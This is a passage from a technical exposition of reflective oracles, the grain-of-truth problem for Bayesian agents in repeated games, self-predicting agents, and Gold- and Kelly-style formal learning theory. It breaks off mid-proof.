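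We can treat q as the completed probability of output 1, and 1 − q as that of output 0. The oracle divides the probability that T runs forever between the two outputs, which turns every semimeasure that such machines define into a probability measure. Under the looser definition, the search may end at different numbers in different runs, and Leike and colleagues take the average of these numbers.

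The stricter definition is necessary when there are three or more output symbols. It uses one number q for each symbol and requires these numbers to add up to 1. Applying the two conditions to each symbol separately would mean that a machine that never outputs anything could get q = 1 for every symbol. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* also allows machines with different output alphabets, such as actions for agents and percepts for environments. A machine that outputs the wrong kind of symbol is treated as if it ran forever.

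### Putnam's construction with a reflective oracle

Putnam's argument rules out any universal predictor that can compute its own diagonal sequence, so a universal predictor that uses a reflective oracle must avoid that argument. For any reflective oracle O, Kusum describes a predictor that a machine with O can approximate to any precision and that is still universal for the class of measures such machines can approximate in this way. For each such measure μ, there is a weight w > 0 such that the predictor gives every string at least w times its probability under μ.

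A machine can carry out Putnam's construction against this predictor by using O to estimate the predictions. As in the proof that M is not estimable, the predictor assigns a probability below 0.6^t to each t-bit string the machine might print. For M, this led to a contradiction because the machine printed one fixed sequence. Here the estimates can depend on the oracle's random answers, so the machine may be a random source.

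The machine must be randomized. If μ is the distribution of its output, the inequality for w shows that μ gives each string of t bits a probability below 0.6^t / w, which is less than 10^(−16) when w = 2^(−20) and t = 100. The predictor gives each bit a low probability only because the machine's output is hard to predict.

### Approximating a reflective oracle

The fixed-point theorem does not show how to find a reflective oracle, or whether any reflective oracle lies within the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and colleagues answer both questions with a search whose guesses converge to a reflective oracle, which is therefore limit computable.

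A program can list all queries in some order. At level k of the search, a partial oracle assigns to each of the first k queries a value from the grid 0, 2^(−k), 2 · 2^(−k), ..., 1. This value is a guess at the probability of the answer 1. There are (2^k + 1)^k partial oracles at level k, which is 3 at level 1, 25 at level 2 and about 10^30 at level 10. (Leike and colleagues count two at level 1, but the proof needs only that the number is finite.)

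To test a partial oracle, we run the machines in its queries and let it answer any queries they make. To avoid overestimating their output probabilities, we follow three rules:

- We stop each machine after k steps.
- If a machine makes a query with value v, we answer 1 with probability v − 2^(−k) and 0 with probability 1 − v − 2^(−k), replacing negative numbers with 0. In the remaining cases we stop the machine without output.
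- We also stop the machine if it makes a query that is not among the first k.

Only finitely many coin flips can occur, so a program can calculate the resulting output probabilities exactly. These probabilities are lower bounds on P₁ and P₀ for every oracle whose answers are within 2^(−k) of the partial oracle's values. The partial oracle passes the test if it meets the two conditions for its k queries when these bounds replace P₁ and P₀.

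A partial oracle at level k + 1 extends one at level k if their values for the first k queries differ by at most 2^(−k−1). This arranges the partial oracles in a tree. Along any branch, the changes after level k add up to at most 2^(−k), which is why the test uses this margin. (The 2016 paper uses half the margin, which is too small, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* corrects it.)

The search follows a branch of partial oracles that pass the test, and backtracks whenever no extension passes. Its correctness depends on three facts.

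The search never runs out of branches, because any reflective oracle O gives an infinite branch when its answers are rounded to the nearest grid values at each level. If a lower bound on P₁ exceeds p, then P₁ does too, so O answers 1, and rounding leaves 1 unchanged. The same argument applies to answers of 0, so the rounded oracles pass at every level.

Backtracking eventually stops at every level, because there are only finitely many ways to reach it and the search never retries one it has abandoned.

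**The values along the final branch converge to a reflective oracle.** As k grows, the machines get more time and can make more queries, and the margin shrinks, so the lower bounds rise to the true P₁ and P₀. If P₁ > p for some query, the lower bound on P₁ eventually exceeds p. From then on the test forces the value 1, so the limit is 1. Similarly, if P₀ > 1 − p, the limit is 0.

Suppose the first query is about the machine that outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, with p = 1/2, and the machine takes ten steps. Up to level 9 we stop it before it outputs anything, so every value passes. At level 10 the lower bounds are 1 − v − 1/1024 for P₁ and v − 1/1024 for P₀, so only 511/1024, 512/1024 and 513/1024 pass. A search that tries small values first has kept the value at 0 through level 9. It must now backtrack to level 2, because a value of 0 there can rise to at most 255/1024 by level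 10. It then has to find a branch such as 0, 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, which converges to the correct value, 1/2.

The search is an explicit algorithm, but the proof that it never runs out of branches assumes that a reflective oracle exists. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* adds tests for the step condition, such as checking that the values for a given machine and input never rise as p rises. The same kind of search then yields a limit computable step reflective oracle for any finite output alphabet.

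### Why no program can compute one

Suppose a program could approximate the answer probabilities of some reflective oracle O to within 1/3. Then a machine T′ could use this program to approximate O(T′, x, 1/2) and output 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

T′ flips no coins and makes no queries, so its output is deterministic. If it outputs 1, then O(T′, x, 1/2) is 1, so the approximation is at least 2/3 and T′ outputs 0. If it outputs 0, then O(T′, x, 1/2) is 0, so the approximation is at most 1/3 and T′ outputs 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no reflective oracle is estimable.

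The earlier machine, which queried the oracle about itself, caused no contradiction because the oracle's answer was random, which made the machine's output random too. T′ uses the probability of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the oracle's randomness doesn't reach its output.

### Reflective oracles and the halting problem

Leike and colleagues show that there is no general method for deciding whether programs halt using a reflective oracle, even though the oracle provides information about what machines output. Suppose some machine T decides halting with a limit computable reflective oracle O, meaning that it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 for every program that halts, and 0 with probability above 1/2 for every program that runs forever.

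1. By the two conditions, the oracle's answer to a query about T with p = 1/2 is then certain and correct for every program. A machine with O can therefore decide halting without any randomness.
2. Because O is limit computable, a machine that decides halting can approximate O's answer probabilities to any precision, by the limit lemma.
3. So a machine with O can approximate O's answer to a query about itself without randomness and output the opposite, which leads to the same contradiction as for T′.

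Leike and colleagues require only that T output 1 with probability below 1/2 for programs that run forever. This version of the claim is false, because a machine without an oracle can meet the requirement by simulating the given program and outputting 1 if it halts. If the program runs forever, this machine never outputs 1. The proof needs T to output 0 in that case.

The argument applies to limit computable reflective oracles, but other reflective oracles can be much stronger. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* proves that if a machine makes no queries, then for any choice of answers about it that is consistent with its outputs, some reflective oracle gives those answers. Let L be a machine that runs forever on every input. Any answer about L is consistent, so some reflective oracle answers queries about L on input x with 1 if program x halts and 0 if it does not. A single query to this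 oracle decides whether a program halts, so the oracle cannot be limit computable.

We can store any other set in the answers about L in the same way. If we store the true sentences of arithmetic, the oracle lies above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. No reflective oracle is computable, but some are limit computable and others lie beyond the whole hierarchy. The definition is useful for classifying agents because we can choose a limit computable oracle.

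### The consistent guessing problem

A halting oracle must be right about every program, but a reflective oracle may give any answer about machines that never output anything. We can study this difference without probabilities in the consistent guessing problem, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named in his blog post *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines*. We get a program that outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. If it outputs something, we must give the same answer. If it runs forever, we must still answer, but may choose either 0 or 1.

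Any reflective oracle solves this problem. We query it about the program with p = 1/2 and keep the first answer so that our answer never changes. If the program outputs 1, then P₁ = 1 and the oracle answers 1; if it outputs 0, then P₀ = 1 and the oracle answers 0.

No program solves this problem, because such a program could separate the programs that output 0 on their own number from those that output 1, and we have already seen that no computable set does this. This is a second proof that reflective oracles are not computable.

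A machine with a halting oracle can solve the consistent guessing problem by checking whether a program halts before running it. But Taylor (2024), in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, proves that every machine fails to solve the halting problem with at least one consistent guesser, an oracle that solves the consistent guessing problem. Taylor's proof describes a machine's run by a list of logical axioms, but we can also search the possible runs directly.

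The set of machines that halt with every consistent guesser is Σ1, because a program can list them. To test a machine M, we run it on all possible sequences of answers in parallel. We drop a sequence if it answers the same query in two ways, or once we find that a program in one of the queries outputs the opposite of the recorded answer. We list M once it has halted on every remaining sequence. If M halts with every consistent guesser, this happens after finitely many steps. Otherwise the unfinished runs would form an infinite tree with finite branching, which must have an infinite branch, and that branch would describe a consistent guesser with which M runs forever.

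Suppose that some machine solved the halting problem with every consistent guesser. We could then rewrite any program that uses a halting oracle to use a consistent guesser instead. The new program would halt with every consistent guesser exactly when the original halts. The halting problem for programs with a halting oracle would then be Σ1. But this problem is Σ2-complete, so no such machine exists.

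The consistent guessing problem thus lies strictly between the computable problems and the halting problem. Aaronson calls it by far the most natural such problem he has seen. But as with reflective oracles, some solutions are very strong, because we can encode any set in the guesses about programs that obviously run forever.

### PA degrees

A set has PA degree if a program can use it to compute a consistent guesser. PA stands for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* gives an equivalent definition in terms of complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, which are theories that include its axioms, prove or disprove every sentence of arithmetic, and never contradict themselves.

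Aaronson's post shows how to get a guesser from such a theory. To guess the output of a program, we search for a proof or disproof of the sentence "this program outputs 1". We always find one because the theory is complete. If the program halts, Peano arithmetic can prove what it outputs, so a consistent theory gives the right answer.

We can also get a theory from a guesser. We start with Peano arithmetic, assuming it is consistent, and go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one. For each sentence φ, we write a program that searches in parallel for a contradiction from the current axioms plus φ and for one from the current axioms plus "not φ". It outputs 0 if it finds the contradiction with φ first, and 1 if it finds the other first. We add φ if the guess is 1 and "not φ" if it is 0. At most one of the two choices leads to a contradiction, and if one does, the program halts, so the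 guess is correct and we add the other.

So a program with access to any reflective oracle can compute a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which no program can do alone. The theory need not be true. It may include the claim that some program halts when that program runs forever, since no finite computation can refute that claim.

### Low oracles

The jump A′ of a set A is the halting problem for programs with oracle A. A is low if A′ is no harder than the ordinary halting problem, that is, if A′ is computable from a halting oracle. Every low set is limit computable, because A is computable from A′ and therefore from a halting oracle. But the halting problem is not computable from any low set A. If it were, A′ would be at least as hard as 0″, which is not computable from a halting oracle.

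Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare's low basis theorem (1972) states that every infinite computable tree of binary strings has a low infinite branch. A comment on Taylor's post uses the theorem to show that some consistent guesser is low, and states without proof that some reflective oracle is also low.

We can encode the search tree of Leike and colleagues in binary strings, because a program can check whether a partial oracle passes the test and each partial oracle has a finite, computable list of extensions. Every infinite branch converges to a reflective oracle, and the values at level k are within 2^(−k) of the limit. The theorem therefore gives a low set from which a program can approximate every answer of some reflective oracle.

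A low oracle of this kind is much less uncomputable than the halting oracles we started with. A halting oracle can decide whether any given program with access to the low oracle halts, including programs that use this access to approximate the reflective oracle's answers about themselves.

Jockusch and Soare also proved that for any infinite computable tree of this kind and any uncomputable set B, some infinite branch does not compute B. In the comments on Aaronson's post, Andrew Drucker uses this to show that no uncomputable set is computable from every consistent guesser. The theorem also applies to the tree of partial oracles, so no uncomputable set is computable from every reflective oracle.

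This partly answers a question that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* leaves open. Every estimable measure is computable with every reflective oracle, and the question is whether any other measures are. The answer is no for measures that put all their probability on a single sequence. If such a measure is computable with every reflective oracle, then so is its sequence. The sequence is therefore computable, which makes the measure estimable.

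## Agents that use a reflective oracle to model agents like themselves

AIXI's mixture ξ covers every computable environment, but an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable, so AIXI may never learn to predict a copy of itself. With a reflective oracle, we can define a class of environments that includes Bayesian agents whose beliefs range over that same class.

### The grain of truth problem

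In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game. Each player has a prior over the other players' policies, updates it after every round, and maximizes its expected discounted reward. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every prior gives positive probability to the policies the others follow (a "grain of truth"), play converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

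The other agents follow policies that are best replies to their own beliefs, so we need a class of policies that contains the best replies to priors over that class. A class that contains only the policies of one Nash equilibrium qualifies, but leaves the agents nothing to learn. The class of all policies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each policy positive probability.

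Leike and colleagues describe a small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. The grim-trigger policy gₜ cooperates until t rounds have passed or the other player defects, and then defects forever. So g₀ always defects, and g_∞ never defects first.

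Against any mixture of these policies, some gₜ is a best reply. After the first defection the opponent will defect forever, so a player should defect too. Before that, the only choice is when to defect first. Two Bayesian players with priors over this class either cooperate forever or defect from some round on.

If we add tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last action, the class no longer always contains a best reply. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and a player believes that its opponent is g₀ with probability 0.9 and tit for tat with probability 0.1, with negligible weight on the rest. Defecting in the first round is worth about 2.39 and cooperating about 2.22, so the player defects. If the opponent cooperated in that round, it is almost certainly playing tit for tat. The player should then cooperate, because restoring cooperation is worth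 about 5.4, compared with 2 for defecting forever. Neither tit for tat nor any grim-trigger policy defects first and then cooperates, so the best reply is outside the class.

We could add this best reply to the class too, but Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this leads to a loop. The larger class changes the other player's beliefs, and its best reply can then become another policy outside the class.

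### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in many repeated games, no class of policies has all of the following properties, which *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* lists:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the others' actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class is closed under simple changes to a policy, such as renaming actions.
- **Purity:** for every policy in the class that randomizes, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
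- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

These properties conflict in Matching Pennies, where player 1 wins if the choices match. Suppose player 2's best reply is deterministic. By the second property, the class also contains a policy for player 1 that always makes the same choice as player 2 and so wins every round. But player 2 learns to predict player 1's choices, so its best reply should eventually win every round.

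In a different result from 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that rational players do not converge to a Nash equilibrium in a game like Matching Pennies if small random real numbers, drawn from a continuous distribution, are added to the rewards. A rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same expected value, and after this change the probability of a tie is 0. The players therefore choose deterministically, and they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions.

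### A class that contains its own best replies

The solution by Leike and colleagues starts from the completed probabilities that a reflective oracle O assigns to every machine's outputs. A binary search for q, the completed probability that a machine outputs 1, queries O instead of running the machine, so it works even if the machine runs forever.

A machine with O can also output 1 with probability exactly q. It generates a random number between 0 and 1 bit by bit while narrowing down q, and stops once it has determined which is larger. It outputs 1 if the random number is smaller than q, and 0 otherwise.

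If we encode percepts as bits, every machine gives an environment that never ends. Completion does not change a machine that already defines a measure, so the class contains all estimable environments. A program can list the whole class by listing all machines, but no program can list exactly the computable measures. Completing machines that output actions similarly gives a class of policies.

The next step is to show that the class contains a Bayesian mixture of its own members. A mixture's predictions are quotients, so, as with M, it may be impossible to approximate them from below. Leike and colleagues avoid the problem with a machine Q that uses its own text. Let ξ̄ be the completion of Q. After history h, Q outputs percept e with probability

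Q(e | h) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(h) · ν(e | h) / ξ̄(h),

where the sum runs over all environments ν in the class and w(ν) is the prior weight of ν. Q estimates ξ̄(h) by binary search. This isn't circular, because h is shorter than he and the search never runs Q. Q can now approximate the quotient from below, which is enough to produce outputs with the right probabilities. If the weights add up to less than 1, Q sometimes runs forever, and the oracle fills in the missing probability. Since completion never lowers a probability,

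ξ̄(he) ≥ ξ̄(h) · Q(e | h) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(he).

So ξ̄ is in the class, and it gives every series of percepts at least w(ν) times its probability under ν.

The last step is to find an optimal policy in the class. For any environment ν in the class, a machine with O can estimate the value of each action to any precision, as a program can for AIMU. To choose between actions α and β with values V(α) and V(β), we construct a machine that outputs 1 with probability

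(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

and 0 otherwise. We then ask the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and take α if it answers 1 and β if it answers 0. For example, if the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65 and the oracle must answer 1. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer either way, but then both actions are optimal. With more than two actions, we compare each one with the best so far.

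AIXI's values are Δ2, but its policy is Δ3 because actions can tie in value. For agents that use a reflective oracle O, a machine with access to O can both estimate the values and carry out an optimal policy. If O is limit computable, the policy's action probabilities are too.

At that level, we can make the policy deterministic. A machine with a halting oracle approximates the probability of α to within 1/4 and takes α if the result is at least 1/2. Whichever action it takes has positive probability under the original policy and is therefore optimal. However, Leike and colleagues note that machines with O typically cannot compute deterministic optimal policies.

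This method does not make AIXI limit computable. For the universal mixtures under which AIXI has no limit computable optimal policy, no machine with a limit computable reflective oracle can estimate the values that AIXI compares. If one could, the method would produce a limit computable optimal policy.

Leike combines these steps to solve the grain of truth problem. For every lower semicomputable prior over the class, a machine with O can carry out a Bayes-optimal policy. An environment made up of a computable game and several such agents is therefore in the class, even if the agents have different priors.

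The class avoids Nachbar's result because it lacks the purity property. With all machines listed as T₁, T₂ and so on, one policy queries the oracle at step t to find which of two actions Tₜ is more likely to take, then takes the other. Every deterministic policy in the class comes from some Tₜ, and at step t it takes an action to which the first policy gives probability 0.

Foster and Young's result doesn't apply because the class is countable, so it cannot include every real-valued change to the rewards. Two actions can still have exactly equal expected values after a computable change. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* explains that the mixture includes machines that sometimes run forever, and the way the oracle completes them can produce such a tie.

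### Nash equilibria and learning in known games

Suppose first that each player knows the game and the others' programs. Each player's program can use these to construct the player's environment, and then use the oracle to choose an optimal action. No program has to simulate another, so there is no infinite regress. In Matching Pennies, the oracle's answers must make both players choose each side with probability 1/2. If player 2 were more likely to choose heads, player 1 would always choose heads, and player 2 would then always choose tails.

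The resulting policies form a subgame perfect Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player acts optimally even after histories that never occur. Since we can choose a limit computable oracle, every computable game has a limit computable equilibrium of this kind.

Bayesian players who do not know each other's policies can also reach equilibrium, under stricter conditions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* uses Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to prove this for computable, infinitely repeated games in which each player

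- knows the game and sees everyone's actions,
- believes that the others choose their policies independently,
- has a mixture over the whole class of policies as its prior for each opponent.

For every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a time after which the players behave almost as in some ε-Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies with a discount factor close to 0, for example, both end up choosing heads about half the time. They randomize even though a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply, because that reply may lie outside the class. The best reply inside the class gets its randomness from the oracle's answers in ties.

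Leike and colleagues claimed in 2016 that this result follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, provided that all players know the game and know that the others are Bayesian. The later paper, which Leike co-wrote, points out that the 2016 paper gave no proof and did not explicitly construct the class of policies. It also shows that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

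### Unknown games

A grain of truth is not enough if the players do not know the game. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents that play Matching Pennies without knowing the rules, or even that there is another player. Agent 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while agent 2 always chooses heads. Agent 1 wins two rounds out of three, so the average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3.

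If the other kept to its sequence, either agent could win every round. Agent 1 would only have to choose heads every time, and agent 2 would have to repeat tails, tails, heads. A suitable "dogmatic" prior prevents each agent from trying this. Let π be the agent's current policy, and let ν be an environment that behaves like the mixture ξ̄ as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once it deviates. Consider the prior

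ξ′ = 0.9 · ν + 0.1 · ξ̄.

The two parts make the same predictions while the agent follows π, so their shares never change. Deviating is worth at most 0.1, because ν gives no reward after a deviation. Following π is eventually worth about 2/3 to agent 1 and about 1/3 to agent 2. If following π is always worth more than 0.1, the agent never deviates. If not, we can reduce the weight of ξ̄ until following π is always worth more than deviating.

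Both agents have a grain of truth, because ξ̄ includes the environment they are in. They learn to predict their rewards correctly, but they never find out what reward the other action would bring. This could not happen if they knew the rules, because Agent 2 would then know that flipping a coin wins half the time on average whatever the other player does, and so would not settle for 1/3.

Agents can avoid this trap with Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, rather than maximizing expected reward under the whole mixture. It follows an optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again. In the example, it draws an environment other than ν about one time in ten. Eventually it draws one for which deviating from π is optimal, and the first reward after the deviation refutes ν.

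If all players use Thompson sampling over the class of environments, then in any computable game and for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of a best reply converges to 1. This holds even if the game is not repeated, and the policies are limit computable.

The players typically don't learn what would happen after histories that never occur, so the equilibrium need not be subgame perfect. The result also compares each player with the best it could still do from its current position, so a player may explore an action that causes permanent harm and still count as successful afterwards.

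*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* also requires the prior weights to be estimable and to add up to exactly 1. Solomonoff's weights add up to less than 1, so drawing an environment from them might never finish. The oracle can complete a Bayesian mixture with such weights, but if it completed each weight separately, the completed weights might not add up to 1.

### Whether agents can share an oracle

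All these results assume that the players use the same reflective oracle. To see why this matters, suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road, and both get a reward of 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Each asks an oracle which side the other is more likely to choose. One consistent reflective oracle may answer "left" about both drivers, and another may answer "right". If one driver uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, they choose opposite sides, although each is certain that they will choose the same one.

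Learning might not solve the problem. If a machine with the first oracle cannot approximate the second oracle's answers, the second driver's policy may be outside the first driver's class, and the first driver would then lack a grain of truth.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* calls the assumption critical and concedes that it is hard to justify as a description of people. It offers three partial answers:

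- An agent that predicts itself can naturally use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment.
- The convergence results should still hold if the environment doesn't use the oracle, as long as it belongs to the class.
- More speculatively, members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle.

Agents could also agree on one program that approximates a limit computable oracle. Their approximations would converge to the same oracle, but at a given moment a faster agent might be using different answers from a slower one.

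### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. It has one mixture over environments and another over policies. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that its later actions will follow its mixture over policies.

For an agent's predictions about itself to be reliable, the class of policies it considers should include its own. Catt and colleagues did not construct a class with this property. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* shows that the class defined by a reflective oracle has it, because a machine with the oracle can again estimate the values and break ties.

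This does not guarantee that the agent learns to act optimally. Suppose action a gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Action b gives nothing at first, but then offers a choice between c, which gives 1 forever, and d, which gives 0 forever. If the agent predicts that it would choose c with probability only 0.1, it expects less reward from b than from a, so it keeps choosing a. It would choose c if it ever took b, but it never observes this. Planning two steps ahead solves this example, but the problem returns if the choice comes after a longer delay.

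Catt and colleagues had conjectured that all reasonable classes satisfy a condition that rules out such failures. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this for Solomonoff priors. For any fixed number of planning steps, there are a universal machine and a computable environment for which the agent never converges to a best response. They also prove convergence for agents that plan further and further ahead with shrinking errors.

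Embedded agents predict their own actions and percepts together, as the output of a single program that describes both the agent and its environment. An agent's action can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. When two identical agents play a single prisoner's dilemma, each can expect the other to make the same choice, so each may cooperate, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires both to defect. With a reflective oracle, embedded agents converge to policies that are approximately best responses given their beliefs, including beliefs about such similarities.

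Meulemans and colleagues object that a reflective oracle assigns the missing probability arbitrarily, ignoring how simple each program is. They propose the reflective universal inductor instead and prove that it exists. Its oracle answers questions only about the predictions of one universal mixture over machines that can query the same oracle. As with M, programs that run forever add nothing to the mixture's predictions.

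The restriction has two drawbacks. A machine must set a limit on its queries before producing each output bit, so agents can plan only approximately and only a finite number of steps ahead. The oracle also describes a single mixture, so all agents must share a prior as well as an oracle.

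## Classifying learning problems instead of agents

AIXI and the agents with reflective oracles are particular learners, and their levels measure how much computation each one needs. Formal learning theory instead classifies learning problems by what any learner, computable or not, can find out about a hypothesis from an endless stream of data.

### Identification in the limit

In 1967 Gold applied his idea of limiting recursion to language learning. A language is a set of sentences, which we can code as numbers. The learner sees a text for the set, which lists all its members and nothing else, in any order and possibly with repetitions. After each item, the learner guesses a program that lists the set. The learner identifies the set in the limit if, on every text for the set, its guesses eventually settle on one correct program. A class of sets is learnable if a single learner identifies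 every set in the class.

The class of all finite sets is learnable. The learner guesses the set of items it has seen so far, which is correct once every member has appeared.

If we add the set of all natural numbers, the class is no longer learnable. Suppose some learner could identify every set in it. We show the learner 0 repeatedly until it guesses {0}, which it must do because 0, 0, 0, ... is a text for {0}. Then we show it 1 until it guesses {0, 1}, then 2 until it guesses {0, 1, 2}, and so on. The result is a text for the set of all natural numbers, but the learner's guess changes infinitely often. The argument also applies to noncomputable learners.

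A learner that is also told which numbers are *not* in the set can learn this larger class. It guesses the set of all numbers until the first non-member appears, and from then on guesses the set of members seen so far.

Johnson (2004) describes how cognitive scientists have used Gold's theorem to argue that knowledge of language is partly innate. They reason that if children never hear which sentences are wrong, something innate must keep them from settling on too large a language. Johnson notes that views differ on what the theorem shows. Its criterion for learning requires success on every text, including one designed to mislead the learner, which is more than a child needs.

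Dana Angluin found a condition that separates learnable from unlearnable families. Beros (2013), in *Learning Theory in the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, states it for families L₀, L₁, ... in which one program decides membership in all the sets. A computable learner can identify such a family exactly when one program can list, for each Lᵢ, the members of a finite subset Fᵢ such that no set in the family contains Fᵢ and is a proper subset of Lᵢ. Once the learner has seen all of Fᵢ, it can guess Lᵢ without risking a guess that is too large. In Gold's example, the set of all natural numbers has no such subset, because each of its finite subsets is in the class.

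*The tolerant learning hierarchy for c.e. sets* (2026) studies how learnability changes when a learner may confuse sets that are similar enough. Suppose the natural numbers code the cells of an infinite grid, and let a family of sets contain the whole first column and, for each i, the set of its first i cells. No learner can identify every set in this family exactly. If we count sets as the same when they differ in only finitely many columns, the problem becomes trivial, because all the sets in the family are then the same. If we instead allow only finitely many errors in each column, the family is still unlearnable.

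### Kelly's correspondence

Kevin Kelly's 1996 book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* studies yes-or-no hypotheses about a data stream. The stream is an infinite sequence z₁, z₂, ... of observations coded as numbers, and a hypothesis is the set of streams on which it is true. A method reads the data so far and outputs 1 for "true", 0 for "false" or a question mark for no opinion. There are several standards of success, and a method must meet them on every possible stream:

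- It verifies the hypothesis with certainty if it eventually outputs a 1, after nothing but question marks, exactly when the hypothesis is true.
- It verifies the hypothesis in the limit if it outputs 1 at every stage from some point on exactly when the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is false, the output may switch back and forth forever.
- It verifies the hypothesis gradually if it outputs fractions that converge to 1 exactly when the hypothesis is true.

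Refuting a hypothesis means the same with "false" in place of "true" and 0 in place of 1. Deciding it means doing both.

We classify a hypothesis by writing it as a formula with number quantifiers, as before, but the computable relation R may now also depend on the stream. Each check of R may use only finitely many observations. This extends the arithmetical levels to sets of streams. The Borel levels, which come from topology, use the same formulas without requiring R to be computable. They describe what an ideal learner can do, one whose method may be any function of the data.

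| A method can … the hypothesis | exactly when its level is |
|---|---|
| verify with certainty | Σ1 |
| refute with certainty | Π1 |
| decide with certainty | Δ1 |
| verify in the limit | Σ2 |
| refute in the limit | Π2 |
| decide in the limit | Δ2 |
| verify gradually | Π3 |
| refute gradually | Σ3 |
| decide gradually | Δ2 |

The table holds for ideal learners when its levels are read as Borel, and for computable learners when they are read as arithmetical. *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (Kelly and Schulte, 1995) credits the computable version of the first six rows to Gold and Putnam.

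Suppose a hypothesis is Σ2, so that it is true of z exactly when ∃a ∀b R(z, a, b). To verify it in the limit, we keep track of the smallest unrefuted a, as in Putnam's construction for Δ2 sets. We output 0 whenever this a changes and 1 otherwise, so our output settles on 1 exactly when some a is never refuted. Conversely, any hypothesis that a method can verify in the limit is Σ2, because it is true exactly when there is a stage after which the method always outputs 1.

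A Π3 hypothesis states that infinitely many Σ2 hypotheses H₁, H₂, ... are all true. To verify it gradually, at stage n we find the first k ≤ n for which the method for Hₖ does not currently output 1, and output 1 − 1/k. If no such k exists, we output 1 − 1/(n + 1). If every Hₖ is true, k grows without limit and our output converges to 1. If some Hₖ is false, our output keeps returning to 1 − 1/k or less.

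Deciding a hypothesis gradually is no easier than deciding it in the limit. Kelly and Schulte point out that if we replace a gradual method's fraction with 1 whenever it is above 1/2 and with 0 otherwise, we get a method that settles.

### Three hypotheses about a stream of bits

"Every item is 0" has the formula ∀n (zₙ = 0), so it is Π1. We can refute it with certainty by waiting for a 1. We cannot verify it with certainty, because after any finite run of zeros the next item may still be a 1. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, trace this argument to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who used it against induction. We can still decide the hypothesis in the limit by answering "true" until the first 1 appears and "false" from then on.

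"There are only finitely many 1s" has the formula ∃t ∀n ≥ t (zₙ = 0), so it is Σ2. Schulte and Juhl's example is the claim that there are finitely many types of elementary particles, where a 1 stands for a year when physicists discover a new type. To verify the hypothesis in the limit, we output 1 after each 0 and 0 after each 1.

No method can refute the hypothesis in the limit. For any method, we can choose the data so that the next item is 0 if the method's latest output was 0, and 1 otherwise. If the method settles on 0, the stream ends in zeros, so the method has refuted a true hypothesis. If it does not settle on 0, the stream contains infinitely many 1s, so the method has failed to refute a false one.

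Background assumptions can lower a learning problem's level in the arithmetical hierarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, updated June 2026) compares the hypotheses "all but finitely many swans are white" and "all but finitely many swans are black". Each is Σ2, and no finite amount of data refutes either. But if we assume that one is true, each is the negation of the other, so both are Δ2 and we can decide between them in the limit. The encyclopedia's method changes its answer when more than 70 percent of the swans seen so far have the other color. Always answering with the color of the latest swan also works.

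"The frequency of 1s tends to 1/2" is Π3. If fₙ is the share of 1s among the first n items, the formula is

∀k ∃t ∀n ≥ t (|fₙ − 1/2| < 1/k).

We can verify gradually that the frequency fₙ tends to 1/2 by outputting 1 − |fₙ − 1/2|, but no method can verify it in the limit. For any given method, we can choose data that make it fail by moving the frequency back and forth between 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/(j + 2), where j is the number of times the method has output something other than 1. If the method settles on 1, j stops growing, so the frequency keeps swinging by the same amount and has no limit. Otherwise j grows forever, the swings shrink, and the frequency tends to 1/2.

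No method can refute the hypothesis in the limit either. Given any method, we build a sequence by alternating 0s and 1s while the method outputs 0. Whenever it outputs anything else, we add enough 1s to raise their frequency to 0.6, then resume alternating.

### A hypothesis that separates the two hierarchies

These three hypotheses have the same arithmetical and Borel levels. "The stream is computable" does not. Its natural formula is

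∃e ∀n ∃s (program e outputs zₙ on input n within s steps),

which is Σ3. But there are only countably many programs, so we can arrange all computable streams in a list f₁, f₂ and so on. No program can produce this list, but an ideal learner does not need one. The formula then becomes ∃i ∀n (zₙ = fᵢ(n)), which makes the hypothesis Σ2 in the Borel sense. An ideal learner can therefore verify it in the limit by going through the list.

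No computable learner can do this. Suppose a computable method verified the hypothesis in the limit. There are two cases:

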